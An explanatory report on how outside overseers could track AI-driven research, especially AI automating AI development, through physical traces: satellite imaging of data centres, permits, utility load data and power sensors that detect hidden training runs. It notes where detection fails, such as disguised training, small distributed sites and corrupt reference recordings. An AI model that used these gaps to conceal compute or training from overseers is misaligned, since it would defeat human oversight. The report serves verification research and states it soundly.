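# Physical traces of AI-driven research as signals for outside oversight

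## What is AI-driven research, and why look for its physical traces?

In AI-driven research, AI systems choose, run and interpret much of the work while people supervise. In computer research, AI systems write code, train models, read the results and decide what to try next. The most important case is research on AI itself. In laboratory research, AI systems direct robots that mix chemicals, grow cells or test materials. Both kinds need buildings, electricity and equipment, and laboratories also need a steady supply of things to experiment on. A physical trace is a material effect of research that someone outside the organisation could observe or find in records.

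Interest in these traces comes from the worry that if AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. This might lead to a fast capability gain, a rise in what AI systems can do that is much quicker than the recent trend and driven mainly by AI's own research. Governments, treaty bodies, independent evaluators and researchers who do not work for the developer would want to notice such a rise early. Outside oversight is monitoring by these groups, and it currently depends heavily on what developers choose to tell them.

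### One cycle on a computer

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into two kinds of job. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Nearly all of this work is text and code, and it has physical effects mainly when a person or an AI system runs the code.

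*When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a miniature version of AI-driven research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a short program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code to try an idea, times the result, and uses the timing to choose the next idea. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. As Anthropic points out, the size of the speed-up depends a lot on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figures themselves. Physically, each pass through this loop only occupies a processor for a while, draws some power and gives off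 some heat.

A bigger example from the same source shows how little physical trace a whole project can leave. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and tried again. Anthropic scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

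Nobody watching a site with 10,000 AI chips from a road, a satellite or a substation would see a project that used $18,000 of computing there. AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts with their supporting equipment, or about one kilowatt each. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, $18,000 would buy 6,000 chip-hours. The site could supply that in 36 minutes, using about 6 megawatt-hours of electricity, which is less than an average American home uses in a year.

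About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. Work on that scale, along with training new models, needs large data centres, which need land, cooling, thousands of chips and a great deal of power. The power may come from the public grid or from on-site generation, which means the data centre makes its own.

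### One cycle in a laboratory

In a search for a better battery material, for example, an AI system proposes a recipe, and software turns the recipe into instructions for machines. Robots weigh out powders, mix them and put the sample in a furnace. An instrument then measures how well the product conducts. The AI system reads the measurement and proposes the next recipe.

In laboratory research, forming ideas and interpreting results leave as few traces as they do in computer research, but each round of experiments uses something up. Someone has to order and deliver the powders, replace worn parts and take away the waste, and most of those steps leave a record with a second company. Suppliers may also do customer screening, a check on who is ordering and whether the stated purpose is legitimate. An overseer with access to enough of the paperwork could try material accounting, which means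 comparing what a laboratory bought or made with what it declared and used, to find what is missing.

Those records do not always point to the organisation doing the research. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose customers specify experiments through software and never handle the equipment. The customer's office may contain only laptops, while the robots, deliveries and waste are at the operator's address.

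Laboratory cycles also take time that more thinking can't remove. Toner and colleagues note that in many fields even the best experts have to learn by trial and error, with each result shaping the next experiment. "Self-driving labs", which have begun to appear in materials science, automate that loop, but it is unclear in how many fields this will work. Some steps can be shortened. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated bulletin on a Chinese financial news site, reports that an Anthropic team working with Claude cut the purification of a protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes. In that case people were still doing the laboratory work with AI help, rather than AI directing robots.

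### How far automation has gone

The best-known numbers come from Anthropic and cover only computer research. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界, which cites the amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to the same prospectus, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average.

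Code is a poor proxy for progress, though. When the multiple stood at eight, in the second quarter, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Claude's share of the code is also imprecise, because it depends on which code is counted. In May 2026 Anthropic put that share at more than 80% of the code it merged, while its leaders were already saying 90% or more in public because they also counted scripts and experimental code.

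A second figure measures AI's role in research more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. (Reuters gives the starting point as 1% in March.) To "lead" is to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. KSL reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and ran no part of it fully autonomously. The 26% is the company's own estimate and rests on ratings by Claude models, which in effect graded Claude's own contribution. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it does mean that nobody outside the company can rerun the measurement.

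METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data to find out whether all this also makes AI improve faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of that acceleration. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, which is still far below 45.

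### Why outsiders want evidence of their own

The public can test only the models that a company has released, and these may not be its strongest. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. That argument fails once unreleased internal models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so tests of public models are also becoming less informative.

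The more direct indicators are internal to the companies. Only the developer knows how it divides its computing between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI, or how large a task it will give an agent without reviewing the work. Public information is incomplete because, according to Toner and colleagues, companies have little incentive to collect the data, much of it is commercially sensitive, and some companies may release it selectively to attract investment. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a performance curve for Anthropic's models, after OpenAI published its own, but notes that labs rarely share this kind of data. Both releases were voluntary, and reporting the other metrics is voluntary too.

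Inviting evaluators into a company helps, but only partly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That aim is reasonable, but it means readers have to trust METR's account instead of Anthropic's.

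METR's earlier experience suggests why a second opinion is worth having. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, but judged Anthropic's own case inadequate, partly because of a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". By November the disagreement was more pressing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the company's models as of mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

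Governments have been less able than METR to see how companies use AI internally. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British AI institutes then assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models that companies used internally. Rapid internal progress could therefore surprise governments.

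Better access would not settle everything, because people can interpret the same evidence in different ways. *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, finds that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Some participants expected automation to compound until AI far exceeded human ability, while others expected it to level off when it reached tasks that AI could not do. Each camp can fit the other's best evidence into its own view. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, the first camp blames poor software tools and expects a sudden catch-up. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, the second camp replies that these were the easy ones, with clear instructions and checkable answers.

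Timing makes this worse. Full automation would require AI to set research directions and priorities, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on progress at that level until shortly before full automation arrives. Hiring patterns could also change late, since a company might sideline its researchers well before it stopped employing them. Toner and colleagues take seriously a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them.

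METR's November result weakens this finding a little, because people with unusual access were able to measure a doubling of pace, at least roughly, while it was under way. But the result doesn't favor either camp, because both expect an early speed-up.

Physical traces appeal to overseers because a developer can withhold documents more easily than it can hide a building. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also wrote, in *When AI builds itself*, that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. The two statements are compatible because a developer can easily hide what the chips in a large data centre are computing, even though the data centre itself is hard to hide.

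### Three questions to keep apart

Much confusion about monitoring comes from treating evidence for one of these questions as if it settled another:

1. Does a facility exist?
2. What is it doing?
3. How fast is capability rising?

Physical evidence is strongest for showing that a facility exists. A data centre or laboratory occupies land, and somebody built it, supplied it and connected it. The failure to worry about is hidden capacity, meaning computing facilities the overseer doesn't know about.

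An overseer who knows that a building is full of AI chips still knows little about how they are used. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments that AI agents designed, or answer customers' questions. Similarly, the same liquid-handling robot can be used for drug development or for harmful work. Treating every busy site as a research site will produce false alarms, which are signals that fire when nothing is wrong, but waiting for unmistakable activity risks missed cases, which are real events that produce no signal.

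Capability is even less closely tied to physical infrastructure. According to Lorica, METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. So an outsider who knew exactly how many chips the company had probably could not have inferred the doubling from that number. The extreme case is software-only acceleration, in which better algorithms and more automated research speed up AI progress on existing hardware.

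A trace that doesn't measure capability can still be useful if it appears early enough. Lead time is the interval between a signal appearing and the event it is used to predict. Construction can give a long lead time, because a data centre has to be built before anyone can run research in it. But it shows only that more research will become possible, not when or whether that research will produce a fast capability gain.

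## What can satellite images and public records show about data centres?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps one of the most detailed public records of large AI data centres. Its researchers use satellite images, building permits and company statements, most of which anyone can get, though the sharper images cost money. Epoch also publishes its method, so outsiders can check where each estimate comes from and which steps are weakest.

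### Finding a site and confirming it

The search for data centres usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media as the main sources of leads. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. In satellite images of Madison County, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites while searching for others, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

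From above, data centres and warehouses are both large flat-roofed buildings. A warehouse has trucks and loading bays around its edges, while a data centre has cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and a building full of AI chips produces so much that it needs cooling equipment on the roof or along the walls, usually visible as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. The backup generators, usually diesel, keep the chips running when the main supply fails. They line the building and look like rows of narrow boxes without fans. The substation brings high-voltage power down to a usable level. In the United States it is typically an open grey slab covered in metalwork, while in China it often has a building over it. Hospitals also have generators and factories have substations, so Epoch looks for all three features together.

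Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less workable as chips use more power, but for now, spotting one depends on knowing what Amazon's buildings look like.

Permits provide much of the information that the images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of its generators. Operators often install enough backup generators to power the whole site at peak demand, in which case the generators' combined capacity roughly indicates the site's power capacity. This method is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. Applications can also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, which images can't show before construction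 starts.

Permit records are patchy, however, especially outside the United States. For a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists satellite images, company disclosures and chip data among its evidence, but no regulatory filings.

Epoch AI relies heavily on free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to date construction. The images arrive roughly every three days, and each pixel covers about ten metres, which is enough to make out cleared land or a new roof if there are no clouds. Because nobody can see the racks being installed, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless there is better evidence, and uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Images sometimes show that a building is in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged one building operational partly from coloured streaks on its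 cooling towers. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a fan leaves a coloured streak only if it is spinning.

### From fans to chips

Once the researchers have a sharp enough image, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, they count the cooling units and the fans on each. They have worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

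IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The overhead term accounts for the heat that power supplies and lights also give off. To get the whole facility's power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model converts these figures to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

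Epoch doesn't expect such close agreement everywhere. How much heat a cooling unit removes depends on how its operator runs it, and the researchers warn that the true capacity could be twice or half their estimate, depending on the fan speed they assume (the *Methodology* now uses a broader term, "operating point"). The errors Epoch has found are smaller. Its model was nearly perfect in the two cases where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere its estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But the researchers had tuned the model on the reference data, so it should do somewhat worse on new sites. Epoch's estimate of its error in IT power is more useful. It estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so if it puts a site at 100 megawatts, there is about a one in five chance that the real number is below 71 or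 above 140.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error than misjudging the fan speed. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. They caught the mistake because their estimate, 1.5 gigawatts, was far too high for a building of that size. They might have missed a subtler mistake, so they prefer to use several sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

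The last step, from power to computing capacity, depends on the chip type, which satellites cannot see. Epoch divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, and then multiplies by the chip's speed. Unless someone has disclosed the chip type, Epoch infers it from who owns the chips and what that company was buying about three months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building there has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 50,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly two kilowatts per chip. Each chip counts as about two and a half H100s, so the building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents.

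With other chips, the estimate of computing capacity would be very different. Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips, has an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power, much more than the Abilene building, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents amount to much less computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows how much a wrong guess about the chips can distort an estimate. In November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while its power estimate only fell from 199 megawatts to 197. Nearly all of the correction came from a revised view of which chips the site used.

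### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch has found

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, so the database covered about 15% of the total. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported this correctly, but a TechSpot story that drew on it described the 15% as the hidden part, which would have meant that Epoch already knew where 85% of the world's AI computing was.

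Epoch AI's database has since grown quickly, to 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch estimates that it covered 46% of global AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a wide 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Growth in coverage seems to be slowing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September figures as 86 sites and 44%, so 13 more sites added only about two percentage points. Some slowing is to be expected, since Epoch mostly looks for the biggest sites first and the world total keeps rising.

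The remaining 54% or so includes data centres that aren't hidden. Epoch leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and it hasn't yet worked through the many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of capacity. Owners, electricity suppliers and neighbours know these buildings exist, so an overseer with legal powers could presumably find many of them by asking. The database doesn't show how much capacity would still be missing after that.

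### Checking companies' claims

Images can also test what companies say about well-known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The federation (FAS) is a nonprofit with long experience of analysing images of nuclear facilities. The study's author had also worked on Epoch's database, so the study isn't an independent check on Epoch's approach.

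Khazna, the company building the Ajman site, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. FAS concedes that Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, but in its ordinary sense the announcement was about four months early.

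The opening date had the same problem. Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which meant completing it in 15 months or less. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months. The images showed construction running well behind that schedule, and by April 2025 the company itself gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

According to FAS, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, but by April 2025 there were 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The authorities approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Someone had commissioned a plane to take the picture that revealed the 35 turbines, so they already had reason to look. FAS argues that a satellite image would have worked as well.

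FAS also estimated the site's power. One substation looked about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts, so the author inferred the same rating, which matched the utility's plans. Those plans were already public, so this is a weaker test than a blind prediction. Epoch's cooling estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

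Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine a data centre's power use, or the type or number of its chips, from satellite images. FAS replies that images are still useful for verifying construction and broadly estimating capacity. Epoch's later results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power and roughly right about chips.

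### Finding sites automatically

Epoch and FAS both depend on people who have some idea where to look, and FAS doubts that images are much use for finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. Software could search a much larger area. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes researcher Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies sites as data centres or not. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

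The split makes physical sense, since a small data centre can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or hotel. But four misses are too few to establish where detection stops working. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also uncertain, because a program that finds 20 sites out of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as one in seven. Clymer could also test only on data centres that somebody had already identified, and the ones that matter most to an overseer may look different.

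A detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, which become the main problem in a wide search. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 100, a search of a million buildings would produce about 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using satellites as a first filter for sites of 10 megawatts and above, then confirming each find with other evidence. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, which is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones would escape detection.

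### How much warning construction gives

The Abilene data centre shows how this works over the life of a project. Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The table is based on Epoch's reconstruction.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 28 June 2025 | Building 1 has its chillers and looks nearly finished | 0 |
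| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars parked neatly outside; Crusoe announces days later that the first phase is live | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | A state filing gives this as Building 2's completion date, and images fit | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in March; Epoch allows a month after Oracle's last statement that only 200 megawatts were running | 509,000 |
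| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors that it has delivered six of the eight buildings | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | Epoch assumes that Building 8 took as long to finish as Building 3 | 1,019,000 |

The first building started running almost 16 months after the land was cleared, and the last two about 29 months after. The clearing gave early warning only to an observer who knew in May 2024 what the land was for. The chillers that mark a building as a data centre come much later. They were in place on Building 1 about three months before it started operating, and crews had installed some of Building 3's about eight months before it did. Permit applications can help identify a site earlier. Cleanview, a market-data firm, records that Crusoe applied for an air permit for its on-site power plant in January 2025, eight months before the first building opened.

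Forecasts based on construction have been reasonably good, though not exact. In November 2025 Epoch expected Abilene to pass one gigawatt of total power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, and Epoch now dates the seventh to about 1 November, so the forecast was roughly four months early. The public record can also lag behind changes at the site. Epoch dates Buildings 5 and 6 to 10 September but added their capacity to its database only on 28 October, according to its change log. For nearly seven weeks, the database understated Abilene's computing capacity by a third.

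The amount of warning varies between sites. Among those in Epoch's first release, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years. In June 2026 the images behind Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* showed earthworks and the beginnings of buildings, with completion projected for 2028. xAI built its first Colossus site much faster, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. A slide deck from the investment firm Bond, citing xAI, puts the build time at 122 days. A company that converts an existing building doesn't need to clear land or put up a new roof, so overseers can't observe what are usually the earliest and most visible stages of construction.

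Construction can also be a misleading sign of future capacity. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. Even a finished site may not run steadily. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems.

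### The work inside

Outsiders often can't tell whose work is running in a data centre. AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch labels some of its entries for owners and users "speculative". An overseer trying to add up one developer's computing would therefore have to guess at some of the buildings, and at how much of each the developer rents.

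Images are also poor at showing how much of its capacity a site is using. Epoch's figures are for capacity, and it estimates that average power use is 60–80% of that. Electricity records are a more natural source for actual use, but thermal images can partly substitute for them. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mining company's data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The image was detailed enough to pick out hot equipment, and SatVu advertised it as revealing activity inside the building. A thermal image can show that machines are running, but not whether they are mining bitcoin or training an AI model.

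Telling one kind of AI work from another is even harder. If OpenAI switched half of the Abilene data centre from serving customers to running AI-designed experiments, the roofs and fans would look the same from above.

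## What does electricity use reveal about research?

A data centre's electricity use shows how hard its chips are working, which is difficult to judge from a satellite image. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia H100 chips in a supercomputer at an American national laboratory. An idle chip drew about 73 watts, and one under a stress test peaked at about 696. At those rates, 100,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts when idle and about 70 at peak, excluding everything else in the building.

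The utility that sells the power usually has the best record of a customer's electricity use. It reads the meter, often every 15 minutes or every hour, and knows the name on the account and how much more power the customer has requested. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, monitors the flow through substations and takes much more frequent measurements to diagnose disturbances. Energy regulators can demand figures from both, but much of what they routinely collect is totals rather than individual customers' readings, which utilities generally treat as confidential. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore class power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation, which a foreign overseer may not get.

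### What the utility sees

Most businesses use much more electricity by day than at night, but a data centre's use is large and nearly flat. Engineers measure flatness by load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors over one day of 98.7% for a data centre that trains models, 92.3% for one that does inference (running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions), and 95.4% for a mixture of the two.

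Those load curves came from a software tool because measured ones were unavailable, and each represents a single chosen day. The real gap may be wider. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes inference as having "pronounced" daily and weekly patterns that follow user activity, while training looks like a steady industrial load from hour to hour. But an hourly record would be weak evidence of what a site was doing, because an inference site with customers in many time zones could also have a flat curve.

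### From chips to megawatts

A commonly quoted figure for 100,000 H100s is about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Adding up the parts gives roughly the same total. The servers that Vercellino and colleagues tested hold four H100s and should each draw up to 3,520 watts, with 2,800 going to the H100s and 720 to the ordinary processors. That makes 880 watts per H100, or 88 megawatts for 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power of the computing equipment, bringing the total to 106–132 megawatts. Networking and storage add some more.

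Other estimates are slightly lower. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, which scales to 120 megawatts for 100,000. The round figure of one kilowatt per chip gives 100 megawatts.

Estimating the number of chips from a site's power draw is harder than the reverse. A site that draws 130 megawatts could have 100,000 H100s running at full power, or about 143,000 if the site is running at 70% of its capacity. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that takes 130 megawatts would take about 32 megawatts on chips three years newer. Chips from the same period also differ a lot, as the Horinger and Abilene sites show.

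### Other customers that look the same

A utility can easily see a flat load of 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but such loads are not unusual. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size, and warned that this was probably an undercount. Most of these data centres did ordinary computing. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use.

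The 2023 count predates much of the AI building boom. Epoch AI's newer list is incomplete and covers only AI data centres, but its 99 sites have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including overheads, an average of about 206 megawatts each. Far fewer customers of any kind use that much power than use 10 megawatts, so the largest AI sites are much easier to pick out in a utility's records.

Cryptocurrency mines are especially easy to confuse with AI data centres, because both are buildings full of chips that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite official US data that identify 137 mining sites in the country, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and some large hospitals and university campuses also run continuously.

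These look-alikes are a bigger problem for someone who has only the load curve than for the utility, which knows which customers are smelters. At 10 megawatts, an overseer with the utility's help could probably check every candidate. At lower power levels, there are too many to check. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, roughly as much as a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, which makes it one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone.

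Small sites matter more if they can work together. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to split a large training run between distant data centres at an acceptable cost. Each data centre could have 5,000 chips and use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on tracking the chips, because power use is too weak a signal for finding sites of that size.

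### Telling training from other work

The most distinctive feature of training is the rhythm of its power use, which utility records are too slow to show. Developers usually train a large model on thousands of chips that calculate together, use less power while they exchange results, and then start again. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this cycle as lasting about a second and cite grid disturbance reports that link AI data centres to swings at about that pace. Training also pauses periodically to save its progress, and *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) notes that the load can then fall sharply and quickly recover.

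*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts that inference will cause smaller power swings than training because it may synchronize fewer servers. But both this paper and Ko and Zhu's use modeled loads because public measurements from large AI sites were not available.

In 2026, researchers published at least four tests of whether a sensor could pick out AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current sensor clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared.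 *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use.

| Study | Evidence | Main result without disguise | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | Detects at least 96% of training runs in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | Permission to install a secure, fast meter |
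| Gargiulo and Kulp | Sensor on one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | Physical access to the chips |
| Kimpson | Sensor on one chip | Flags at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contain training | Physical access, a declaration of the work, and clean reference recordings |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training | Readings that the operator cannot alter |

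All four methods require someone to let the overseer in to fit the sensor, so they need either the operator's consent or a law requiring the operator to allow it. Some of these papers describe external sensors as working without the operator's cooperation, meaning that the operator can't falsify the readings.

The site meter would be the least intrusive because it stays away from the chips. It would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary billing meter would miss the rhythm. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues address this by accumulating evidence over a whole day. In their simulation, this also caught most of the runs that an operator had tried to disguise in ways that somewhat impaired the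 training. They acknowledge that other work with a regular rhythm, including some large batches of inference, could set off the alarm. Equipment that smooths a site's load to protect the grid could also weaken the signal, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

Sensors on individual chips have been tested on real hardware, but at far below the scale of a data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the model's internal values, a step that inference doesn't have. All the recordings came from one chip, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work on others.

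Rahman and Tajdari covered much more hardware, with 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for the disguised training that was hardest to detect. Even when nothing was disguised, they wrongly flagged about 3% of 30-second windows that contained no training. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips that only served customers would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. An overseer would have to combine readings from many chips before drawing a conclusion.

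Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work. The overseer records a chip doing each permitted task, and later flags anything that looks different. The method found all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. If they leave out a permitted task, the alarm goes off almost constantly, which at least shows the overseer that something is wrong. Corrupt recordings can cause the method to miss training without any sign of failure.

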